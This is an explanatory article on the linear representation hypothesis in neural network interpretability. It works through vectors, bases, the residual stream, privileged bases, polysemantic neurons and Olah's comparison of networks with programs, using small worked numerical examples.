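# Neural network activations as linear combinations of feature vectors

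## Activations, vectors and directions

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the network's internal settings, called weights, until the outputs fit the data. Nobody decides what the numbers between the input and output should stand for or labels them afterwards. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what they stand for. Much of it assumes the linear representation hypothesis: roughly, each thing a network represents has its own direction in a space of many dimensions, and the lists of numbers are sums of such directions. Stating this precisely takes a little linear algebra, nearly all of which can be drawn in two dimensions.

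### Vectors and directions

An activation vector a is the list of d numbers that one layer of a network produces for one input. In a language model, each position in the text has its own vector. OpenAI's GPT-3, an example in *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson, 2024), splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and has a vector of 12,288 numbers for each token.

When d = 2, we can draw a vector as an arrow on paper. The vector (3, 4) goes three steps right and four steps up. A layer's activation space contains all of its activation vectors, and for GPT-3 this space has 12,288 dimensions. Nobody can picture that many dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same as in two, with longer lists of numbers.

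Adding two vectors means adding their matching entries, so (3, 4) + (4, −3) = (7, 1). In a drawing, this means placing the tail of the second arrow at the tip of the first. Scaling a vector means multiplying every entry by the same number. Twice (3, 4) is (6, 8), an arrow that points the same way and is twice as long. Multiplying a vector by a negative number reverses its direction. A weighted sum, or linear combination, scales several vectors and adds the results.

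The vector (3, 4) has length 5, by the Pythagorean theorem. Dividing it by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length 1. A vector of length 1 is called a unit vector. Unit vectors differ only in which way they point, so "direction" and "unit vector" mean the same thing in most of this literature.

The most important operation in what follows is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the products. For example, (3, 4) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. When one of the vectors is a unit vector, the dot product measures how far the other extends in its direction. Here that is the full length of (3, 4), because both vectors point the same way. The vector (4, −3) is at a right angle to (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Vectors whose dot product is zero are called orthogonal. A negative dot product means that one vector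 points partly in the opposite direction to the other.

A sum of vectors is easy to separate into its parts when the vectors are orthogonal. If we add two orthogonal unit vectors and measure the sum along the first, we get exactly 1, as if the second were absent. In an example from *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), the two vectors are only 72 degrees apart, and the measurement is 1.31. The extra 0.31 comes from the second vector, which points slightly along the first, but we can't tell from the measurement alone how much each vector contributed.

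### One vector, two sets of coordinates

The vector (3, 4) is 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a basis, a set of vectors whose weighted sums produce every vector in the space, each in exactly one way. The weights that produce a vector are its coordinates in that basis. Every basis of a d-dimensional space has d vectors, and at most d directions in the space can all be orthogonal to one another.

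The standard basis has one vector for each number stored in an activation. It is convenient but not geometrically special, and the same activation can have quite different coordinates in another basis. For example, suppose an invented layer has only two numbers, with the direction f_1 = (0.6, 0.8) representing "this text is in French" and f_2 = (0.8, −0.6) representing "this sentence is a question". These are orthogonal unit vectors, so they also form a basis, and any vector's coordinates in that basis are its dot products with f_1 and f_2.

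| Input | Coordinates in the standard basis | Coordinates in the basis f_1, f_2 |
|---|---|---|
| A French statement | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| An English question | (4, −3) | (0, 5) |
| A French question | (7, 1) | (5, 5) |

The middle column shows what a researcher would see after printing the layer's activations, and it looks like noise. The first number is 3 for a French statement and 4 for an English question, so it hardly separates the two. The second number drops from 4 to 1 when a French statement becomes a French question, although the amount of French has not changed. The right-hand column describes the same three arrows in a form anyone could read, but only someone who already knows f_1 and f_2 can write it.

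### What a layer computes

A basic layer applies a linear map and then a nonlinearity, which Levine writes as σ(Wx + b). Here x is the incoming vector, W is a matrix (a rectangular table of weights), b is a list of constants called the bias, and σ is a simple function that acts on each entry separately. Each row of W is itself a vector, and multiplying W by x means taking the dot product of x with every row. The linear part of a layer therefore measures how far x points along many directions at once, then adds a constant from b to each measurement.

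A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Without a nonlinear function between layers, a deep network could compute only what a single linear layer can, because composing linear maps produces another linear map.

Sanderson illustrates the roles of the linear map and the ReLU with an invented mechanism for storing the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. In this example, one direction represents the first name Michael, a nearly orthogonal direction represents the surname Jordan, and one row of W is the sum of the two. The row's dot product with an incoming vector is about 2 if the vector contains both names and at most about 1 otherwise. Adding a bias of −1 reduces these values to about 1 and at most about 0, and the ReLU sets any negative values to 0. The output is therefore about 1 for Michael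 Jordan and about 0 for Michael Phelps. A linear map alone could not do this, because half of the name would always produce half of the response.

A second matrix then turns the outcome back into a vector of the original size. One of its columns is a "basketball" direction. The layer multiplies this column by the outcome, which is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for anyone else, and adds the result to the output. The outcome is the value of a neuron, the usual word for a single coordinate just after the nonlinearity. GPT-3 has just under 50,000 neurons in each such block, four times the width of the block's input and output vectors. Sanderson warns that real neurons very rarely represent a concept as clean as "Michael Jordan".

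### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), like the one in the basketball example, process each position separately. The model keeps a running vector for each position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector.

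The stream's vector after a given layer equals the token's starting vector plus every update that the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field). This formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer, most of which can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The idea goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which likens the stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative. The paper reports hints that some neurons do this. According to the paper, the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

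A residual-stream vector is by construction a sum of layer outputs, each of which may mix any number of concepts. The architecture does not determine whether the vector is also a sum with one term per concept.

### Why the raw numbers tell a person little

Activations are hard to interpret partly because there are so many of them. For a single token, GPT-3's residual stream takes on about 1.2 million values across its 96 MLP blocks, and the neurons inside those blocks account for another 4.7 million. People can work with far larger databases because the columns are labeled, but activations have no labels. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a model's internal state as "a long list of numbers" without a clear meaning. Conversation with Claude shows that it can handle a wide range of concepts, but looking at the list does not reveal them.

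The residual stream gives a further reason to doubt that a single number has a meaning of its own. Layers take input from the stream and add output to it through matrices, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust those matrices to compensate. The model would behave identically, but the numbers in its stream would be different. The French question might be (7, 1) in one version and (5, 5) in the other.

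Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a transformer with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream, after replacing its normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike. A random rotation changed the model's prediction error only slightly, by much less than the variation between training runs that start from different random weights. They also explain that in an arbitrary basis, a concept that lies along some direction spreads over all the coordinates and contributes roughly 1/√d of its size to each, where d is the number of dimensions. That fraction is about 3 percent for their model and would be less than 1 percent for GPT-3. Each coordinate therefore combines small contributions from all the concepts active at the time.

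Individual coordinates in a real residual stream can be unusual, which should not happen if the basis is arbitrary. The experiments started from Tim Dettmers's finding that certain coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. A typical layer in the smaller model had 20 to 60 such coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream, so those values are evidently not necessary for learning. The researchers mainly suspect Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales the adjustment to each weight separately and so treats the stored coordinates differently from other directions, but they do not consider the question settled.

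Inside an MLP, however, the choice of axes affects the result, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. It turns the vector for the English question in the table from (4, −3) into (4, 0). The new vector's coordinates along f_1 and f_2 are 2.4 and 3.2, so it now represents the sentence as partly French. If the ReLU had acted on the coordinates along f_1 and f_2 instead, it would have left (0, 5) unchanged. Interpretability researchers therefore say that the MLP's activations have a privileged basis, and it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models, and that many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

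Nobody can understand a space of thousands of dimensions all at once, so Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, concludes that researchers have to break activations into pieces that they can understand more or less independently. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, reaches the same conclusion by comparing networks with computer programs. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) states the assumption about what these pieces are: the variables with which a network computes correspond to unit vectors in activation space, and every activation vector is a weighted sum of those vectors, with weights that indicate which variables are active. When a vision model processes a photograph of a dog, the activation vector at some layer might be a certain amount of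 a "dog fur" direction, plus some "grassy texture", plus some "partial nose", plus other directions that may match nothing a person has a word for.

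## Olah's comparison between networks and computer programs

Olah's informal essay of June 2022 gave Hänni and colleagues the idea that a network computes with variables. A compiled program, or binary, is a long string of machine instructions without the programmer's variable names or comments, and reverse engineers work out what it does. Olah thinks mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover a network's algorithms from its weights, is the same kind of work, and he matches the parts of a network to the parts of a program.

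| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Parameters (the weights and biases) |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron, or feature direction |

Part of this is older. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, had already compared weights with compiled instructions and neurons with registers, the small storage slots inside a processor. Olah uses the comparison to argue about what interpretability researchers should work on. His argument has four premises:

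1. A network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by checking its output on each one.
2. Programs have the same problem, and reverse engineers get around it because code is a short description of what the program does on every input. A network's parameters are a description of this kind too.
3. An instruction means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what its variables stand for, and to learn that, the reader must first divide the memory into variables.
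4. Activations play the part in a network that memory plays in a program.

Understanding a network through its parameters therefore requires dividing its activations into parts that can be understood separately. Olah concludes that finding these parts is arguably the central task of the field.

### Too many inputs

The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels can take 2^400 forms, or about 10^120. Machine learning researchers usually worry about the curse because a network has to learn from limited data. Olah points out that it also affects the person studying the network, who has limited time.

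Olah says he was once quite invested in trying to understand networks only on realistic inputs. Almost all of those 10^120 images look like static, and the realistic ones occupy a much smaller region with fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. He gave up this approach because the manifold must still have very many dimensions. An arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side, and each such change leads to another realistic photograph. He doesn't estimate the number of dimensions, but his example is hard to dispute.

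Olah mentions two other approaches. Researchers can study toy networks with only a few inputs, or they can study how a network behaves close to one particular input. Saliency maps, which are pictures of which parts of an input affected the output, roughly do the latter. Neither approach gives a general account of a realistic network.

Parameters, by contrast, describe the whole function, and there are finitely many of them. There may be hundreds of billions, but Olah replies that compiled operating systems are also very large and that people often manage to understand them eventually. He expects interpretability to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and thinks people who hope for a short explanation of a network will probably be disappointed.

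### Instructions need variables

Olah's example of an instruction is y = x + 5, which we can't interpret unless we know what x and y are. Similarly, we can't interpret a weight of 0.7 between two neurons without knowing what the neurons represent. Voss and colleagues faced this problem when they studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. For each neuron, they generated an image that activates it strongly and used the image as a kind of variable name. They could then interpret the weights leading into a "car" neuron, which responds to windows above wheels.

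The variables x and y, in turn, ultimately get their meaning from what the program does with them. A researcher therefore can't determine what all the variables are before looking at the weights.

A network can sometimes be understood without interpreting its activations, just as a programmer can sometimes describe a function by its arguments and return value alone. Elhage and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, did this for small transformers that have attention layers but no MLPs. Running such a model once gives its attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from each of the others. If these patterns are held fixed, the scores for the next token are a linear function of the input tokens. Multiplying the model's matrices together then gives tables whose rows and columns are tokens. We already know what tokens mean, so we can read these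 tables without interpreting the activations.

Such a table can explain a model's mistakes. If one attention head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because it selects the earlier word separately from determining the effect on the next word.

The exception is limited. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one of these tables has about 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues compare understanding it to looking at a giant linear regression. The algorithm is no longer mysterious, but it is too large to keep in one's head. More importantly, MLPs contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and their nonlinearity prevents this kind of analysis. Many attention heads also interact with MLPs, so researchers can understand less than a third of the parameters this way. To understand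 the rest, they need some way to divide up the activations.

A different objection is that modules matter more than variables. Programmers often use modules, and networks seem to have some too. Some layers of InceptionV1 split into parallel branches, and neurons with similar roles tend to be in the same branch. According to Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill*, all the curve-related neurons in one layer are in a single branch.

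Olah agrees that modules help, but he thinks variables are what make understanding possible. A program written as one giant function would be difficult to follow, but one whose memory didn't divide into coherent variables seems "terrifying" to him. He adds that interpretable features would provide the ultimate kind of modularity, because each parameter would connect two features and a researcher could consider it on its own. His case is perhaps stronger than he makes it, because modules in a network pass activation vectors to one another, and a researcher who had found every module would still have to work out what those vectors mean.

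### Programs have designers

The most serious difference between programs and networks is that a reverse engineer knows a program has variables because a programmer put them there, while nobody put any into a network. Olah's essay doesn't address this directly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already noted in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight, discovers a network's computation automatically, and that the result can be hard to interpret.

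Olah notes that most bytes in computer memory hold one thing, although in principle each of a byte's eight bits could stand for something unrelated. His reasons are that programmers find simple layouts easier to think about and that hardware often handles them more efficiently. Only the second reason has a counterpart in neural network training. Processors have operations that act on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep related information together in a byte. Similarly, activation functions act on single coordinates, which may make training more likely to give each feature its own coordinate.

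Two years earlier, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had compared networks to living things instead. It proposed that features are the fundamental units of networks, much as cells are the fundamental units of living things. Nobody designed cells, so separable parts can exist without a designer, though this doesn't prove that networks have them. *Zoom In* called its claims deliberately speculative. It also recalled that Theodor Schwann, an early cell theorist, made three claims about cells in 1839, and that one of them, that cells form in the way crystals do, was "horribly wrong".

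Olah is similarly cautious in the 2022 essay, where he asks the reader to assume "for a moment" that networks operate on independent, interpretable features. His argument shows that reverse engineers need such features, but not that networks have them. If trained networks had no separable variables, he could still be right about what understanding them requires, but mechanistic interpretability would fail.

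### Why neurons might be the variables

If activations do have parts, neurons are the obvious candidates. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) connects this idea to the neuron doctrine, which held that we can understand a neural network by understanding how individual neurons respond and what they do in larger circuits. That approach had a long record of success with brains, but it isn't obvious why a feature in an artificial network should correspond to a neuron.

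In some parts of a network, there is no reason to expect features to align with individual coordinates. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, have coordinates as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues call such coordinates a non-privileged basis, and they normally reserve the word "neuron" for the coordinates of a privileged one.

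The basis inside an MLP is privileged. If each feature has its own coordinate, a layer with a ReLU can use the bias on that coordinate to remove weak values of the feature without affecting any other feature. If two features are both spread across the same two coordinates, removing part of one coordinate changes both features, as happened when the ReLU made an English question look partly French. Training might therefore favor giving each feature its own coordinate. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* calls this the privileged basis hypothesis.

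*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) gives a slightly different version of the hypothesis. If one of two neurons has a positive value and the other a negative one, the ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so only the first neuron is active. Under this version, the neurons most often active alone should be the most interpretable.

The training algorithm can also single out coordinates, and researchers suspect that Adam does this in the residual stream. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that rotating a network's parameter space before training and undoing the rotation afterwards doesn't change the model that plain stochastic gradient descent produces, but does change the one that Adam produces.

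Experimental evidence suggests that activation functions affect how interpretable neurons are. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), published the same day as Olah's essay, reports that changing the activation function in a transformer's MLPs significantly increased the fraction of neurons that seemed to match concepts people could recognize, according to randomized and blinded tests. The models performed about as well as before. The paper also reports signs that the change made some features easier to understand by hiding others more deeply.

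### Why neurons are often not enough

A privileged basis makes it possible for features to line up with neurons, but many don't. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle property, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate the neuron. The images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing that linked them.

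Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron with a single meaning monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons also occur in language models. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found that the neurons they examined in a small language model each responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can consider them individually. Olah compares this to a program with a very strange memory layout, which might still be possible to reverse engineer but would be much harder.

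The usual explanation for neurons that respond to more than one feature is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so some features must share neurons. But features can also share neurons when there are enough for each to have its own. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out that a network may represent a feature as a combination of several neurons even when the basis is privileged, and each of those neurons then responds to more than one feature.

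Either way, the variable may be a weighted combination of neurons, which is a direction in activation space. A single neuron is a special case. The third neuron's direction, for instance, is (0, 0, 1, 0, …, 0). A search over directions therefore includes every neuron, along with infinitely many other candidates.

### Neurons against random directions

Szegedy and colleagues asked whether neurons are better candidates than directions chosen at random. They searched images not used in training for those whose activation vectors in a chosen layer had the largest dot products with a chosen direction. When the direction belongs to a neuron, these are the images that activate the neuron most. They then repeated the search with random directions.

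Szegedy and colleagues first tried this with handwritten digits. The top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The results were similar for AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. They concluded that neurons were no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents, and that most of the meaning is in the space as a whole.

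If every direction is equally meaningful, no particular set of directions can be the network's variables, which is a problem for Olah's argument as well as for the idea that neurons are special. But the evidence was thin. The researchers judged the images by eye and looked only at the highest-scoring ones, and they acknowledged that this doesn't explain how a direction responds to other inputs. We should also expect some resemblance among the images that score highest in any direction, since their activation vectors all extend unusually far in that direction.

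In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the concepts that units detected instead of judging the units by eye. They studied 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that had learned to recognize places, using images in which people had outlined about 1,200 visual concepts. For each unit, they marked the parts of the images where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent. They called the unit a detector for a concept if the overlap between the marked area and the concept's area was more than 4 percent of their combined area. They then rotated the layer's activations at random and counted the detected concepts again.

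The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it. The count fell by 80 percent, and smaller rotations produced smaller drops. If all directions were equally meaningful, the count should have stayed about the same. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found that for most concepts, the best single unit was a better match than the best direction from a random rotation.

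Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, wrote that both results matched their own experience. Random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than neurons did. They also found that some combinations of neurons made sense, such as a "black and white" neuron added to a "mosaic" neuron, which gave a direction for black-and-white mosaics. But they wrote that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones exist.

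Those experiments used vision models. For language models, most researchers came to regard neurons as the wrong unit, but two studies from 2026 suggest that they dismissed neurons too readily. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They looked for a small set of coordinates that would preserve this behavior when they fixed all the others at their average values. The set was about 100 times smaller when they used MLP neurons, measured just after the nonlinearity, than when they used the outputs of the same MLPs, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons. They think the privileged basis explains the difference. With a better method for choosing the coordinates, about 200 neurons reproduced the behavior almost perfectly. Neurons chosen this way also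 did as well as the directions learned by sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to find features.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are learned replacements for MLPs with only a few features active at a time. Neurons had about as clear a meaning as transcoder features when judged only by their strongest activations, but were noticeably less clear over a wider range of activations. Looking only at the strongest activations can therefore make a neuron's meaning seem clearer than it is, and may have done the same for Szegedy and colleagues' random directions.

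Many of the transcoder features were close copies of single neurons. Across 13 transcoders, these copies generally accounted for a large share of feature activity in late layers, often more than half, but were much less common in early layers. Neurons did badly on very specific features. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, choosing for each phrase the learned feature and the neuron that best detected it. The learned feature's strongest example contained the phrase 75.6 percent of the time, compared with close to zero for the neuron. Neurons are evidently not arbitrary directions in an MLP, but they don't capture everything that researchers can find there.

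### What the essay leaves open

Olah argues that people can understand a network by reverse engineering it only if its activations divide into separable variables. He says much less about how the network stores those variables. He treats a feature as a direction, often one that lines up with a neuron, but the comparison with programs doesn't require this. A program still has variables whether it gives each one its own byte, packs eight yes-or-no variables into one byte, or compresses its data so that no single location holds any one variable.

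Elhage and colleagues therefore treat decomposability and linearity as separate properties. A representation is decomposable if it consists of features we can understand independently, and it is also linear if those features correspond to directions. A network's representations could be decomposable without being linear.

Hänni and colleagues also separate the question of what activations store from the question of how they store it. They describe Olah as suggesting that activations store the values of a network's "natural variables", which is their phrase and doesn't appear in his essay. They add their own assumption that the network represents these variables as a weighted sum of unit vectors.

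## What the linear combination claims

Hänni and colleagues write their assumption as an equation:

a = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + … + c_m f_m

The vector a is a layer's activation for one input. Each of the layer's m features has a direction f_j and a coefficient c_j, which indicates how strongly the feature is active on this input. Only the coefficients change from input to input. In the invented layer with a direction f_1 = (0.6, 0.8) for French and f_2 = (0.8, −0.6) for questions, a French statement has the activation 5 f_1 + 0 f_2, and a French question has the activation 5 f_1 + 5 f_2.

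A researcher who runs a network on many inputs observes only the activations on the left-hand side. The directions, the coefficients and usually m are unknown, and each activation space has its own set of them.

### Lengths, signs and the zero point

The equation depends only on the product of each coefficient and its direction. Five times (0.6, 0.8) is the same vector as ten times (0.3, 0.4), so researchers have to choose how to divide the size between the two. Hänni and colleagues give every direction length 1, so a coefficient of 5 means that the feature contributes a vector of length 5, whatever the feature is. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) instead uses the feature's vector to represent both the direction and the strength of the encoding. This suits a yes-or-no feature, because a coefficient that can only be 0 or 1 can't represent how strongly the feature is encoded.

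*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the coefficient of a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness or redness, to measure how much of that property the input has. Other features, such as being about a particular person, don't come in degrees. For these, the paper takes the coefficient to measure roughly how much evidence the input provides for the feature, or how much the feature matters for predicting the next token.

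The equation allows negative coefficients, which suit a property with two opposite ends. For example, one direction could represent praise when its coefficient is positive and criticism when it is negative. A negative coefficient is harder to interpret for a property like dog fur, because a photograph can't contain a negative amount of it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) describes a strong variant of the hypothesis that allows only non-negative coefficients. Under this variant, praise and criticism would count as two features, even if their directions were exact opposites. Activations just after a ReLU also have no negative entries, so a direction with a negative entry could never be active there by itself.

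Many versions also add a constant vector, called an offset, to the sum. Without an offset, the activation must be zero whenever no feature is active, and there is no reason to expect that. Sparse autoencoders learn an offset, subtract it before they compute the coefficients, and add it back at the end. Principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions, uses the average activation as the offset. Hänni and colleagues describe this as treating the average as one more feature, present in every activation.

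The offset affects the signs of the coefficients. Suppose a feature's coefficient is 4 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. If we measure from the average activation instead, the coefficients become 2 and −2. A negative coefficient may therefore mean only that a feature is less active than usual.

### Which part is linear

"Linear" describes the step from coefficients to activations. Adding two lists of coefficients produces the sum of their activation vectors. The step from the input to the coefficients can be as complicated as the layers that compute it, and Elhage and colleagues think features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. In Sanderson's basketball example, the network needed a ReLU to compute whether both names were present, but it then stored the answer as a multiple of one direction.

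A layer can represent one quantity linearly and a closely related quantity nonlinearly. If the coefficient on some direction is the logarithm of a city's population, the layer represents the logarithm linearly but the population nonlinearly. As Elhage and colleagues note, whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines the hypothesis relative to a list of properties of the input, such as "is written in French" or "contains a dog". A layer satisfies the hypothesis for that list if each property has a fixed vector and, on inputs from a given distribution, the activation is approximately the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the value of its property. The same layer could fail to satisfy it for a different list.

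### The objection that the equation is trivial

Every vector in a d-dimensional space is a weighted sum of the vectors in any basis, and d directions chosen at random almost always form a basis. GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 dimensions, so if we chose 12,288 random directions in it, the equation would hold exactly for every activation, even if the model were untrained.

Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that the equation alone is informative only when m is smaller than d. All the activations must then lie in a space with fewer than d dimensions, which they call a surprising property for a large set of vectors. But many researchers expect m to be larger than d, and then the hypothesis needs further constraints.

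The feature directions are the same for all inputs, a constraint that is easy to overlook because it is already in the notation. If they could vary between inputs, we could describe any activation as a multiple of its own direction, with a single feature active each time.

Sparsity is a much stronger constraint. In a random basis, nearly all the coefficients of a typical activation are nonzero. Suppose instead that at most k coefficients can be nonzero, where k is smaller than d. In three dimensions with k = 1, every activation must lie on one of m lines through the origin. With k = 2, it must lie on one of a limited number of planes. A randomly chosen vector would almost never lie on one of these lines or planes, so if all of a network's activations did, that structure would need an explanation.

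Sparsity works as a constraint only if the number of directions, m, is also limited. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) credits Leo Gao, who worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, with the point that an autoencoder with enough directions could learn a separate one for each data point. Every activation would then have exactly one active feature, and researchers would learn nothing about the network. In practice, researchers also accept approximate matches, which loosens the constraint further.

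Even a short list of sparse directions might reflect accidental patterns in the data. Most researchers therefore want the coefficients to represent properties of the input or steps in the network's computation. They also want the network to use these coefficients, so that changing one changes the output in the way its meaning suggests.

That last requirement can also be met trivially. Makelov and colleagues tested dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, by editing its activations so that the model would treat one name in a sentence as another. The same edit is possible with a dense sum of random directions if enough coefficients are changed, or by replacing the whole activation with the desired one. They therefore tracked how many features each edit changed and how large the edit was.

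Hänni and colleagues' equation includes only the fixed directions. They add sparsity when they discuss the case of many features, whereas Makelov and colleagues include sparsity and non-negative coefficients in the strong variant itself. Two papers that assume the linear representation hypothesis may therefore be assuming different things.

### Three directions in a plane

When there are more feature directions than dimensions, the same activation can be written as different linear combinations of them. For example, let d = 2 and m = 3, with f_1 = (1, 0), f_2 = (0, 1) and f_3 = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals both 2 f_3 and 1.2 f_1 + 1.6 f_2. It also equals any weighted average of these two combinations, such as f_3 + 0.6 f_1 + 0.8 f_2.

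The activation doesn't determine which of these is correct. The sparsest answer is 2 f_3, which has one active feature instead of two or three. Choosing it relies on an assumption about how the network works, and the choice would be wrong if the first two features were in fact active in those amounts. The conditions under which the sparsest answer is unique are a separate mathematical question.

Dot products don't settle the matter either:

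| | f_1 | f_2 | f_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients if only f_3 is active | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Coefficients if f_1 and f_2 are active | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Dot product of each direction with (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 |

If only f_3 is active, the dot product of a with f_1 is still 1.2, although the coefficient of f_1 is zero. This is because f_3 points partly along f_1. Their dot product is 0.6, and f_3 has a coefficient of 2, so f_3 contributes 1.2. In general, the dot product of a with f_i equals c_i plus a term for every other active feature, which is that feature's coefficient times the dot product of its direction with f_i. These additional terms are called interference.

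The example exaggerates the problem, because three directions in a plane have to be close together. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) use the same equation in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* and explain that dot products give approximately the right coefficients when few features are active and the directions are nearly orthogonal. If every pair of directions has a dot product of at most 0.01 and ten features are active with coefficients of at most 1, the error in each coefficient can't exceed 0.1.

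### Addition and scaling

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) defines a linear representation with the same weighted sum. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that this definition had treated two different claims as one. One is that each feature is one-dimensional, with a single direction and a single number. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Work by Engels and colleagues on multidimensional features had led him to reconsider the definition.

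Olah now reserves the term "linear representation" for the second claim, which has two conditions:

- Composition as addition: the network represents several features together by adding their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: the network represents more of a feature by making the same vector longer.

The French example meets both conditions. Adding the vectors for a French statement and an English question gives the vector for a French question, and a text twice as strongly French would have a vector twice as long.

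A layer could break one of these rules. It might represent French questions with a vector unrelated to the vectors for French and for questions. Or it might represent loudness by a vector's angle, so that the vectors for a whisper and a shout point in different directions.

A feature can meet both conditions and still have more than one direction. For example, a layer could arrange colors in a circle, with each color's arrow growing longer as the color becomes more intense, and add this arrangement to other features. The conditions do limit the shapes such a feature can take.

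Olah considers mathematical linearity the deeper of the two claims. If some features turn out to have several dimensions, he expects most interpretability work to adapt with little change. If representations aren't mathematically linear, he thinks researchers would have to start over and reconsider even how to think about weights. He isn't at all confident that any of these definitions will last. He also considers a third condition, that a linear function should be able to recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but isn't sure it belongs in the definition.

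### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat this third condition as a separate claim. They call the weighted sum linear representation, and they use linear accessibility for the claim that each feature j also has a probe vector b_j whose dot product with the activation equals c_j, up to a small error. Accessibility matters for the network's own computation as well as for researchers, because a neuron begins by taking a dot product, so the next layer can use an accessible feature in a single step. Garg and colleagues note that people have often treated the two claims as equivalent, and quote a passage from *Toy Models of Superposition* as an example.

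The paper's illustration has two features, "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors aren't orthogonal. It gives no numbers, but we can take f_cat = (1, 0) and f_happy = (0.6, 0.8). A text about a happy cat might have the activation 2 f_cat + 3 f_happy = (3.8, 2.4). Its dot product with f_cat is 3.8, nearly twice the correct coefficient of 2.

We can measure "cat" better with a probe vector orthogonal to f_happy. The vector b_cat = (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with f_cat and 0 with f_happy. Its dot product with the activation is 3.8 − 1.8 = 2, the correct coefficient for "cat". Similarly, b_happy = (0, 1.25) gives 3 for "happy".

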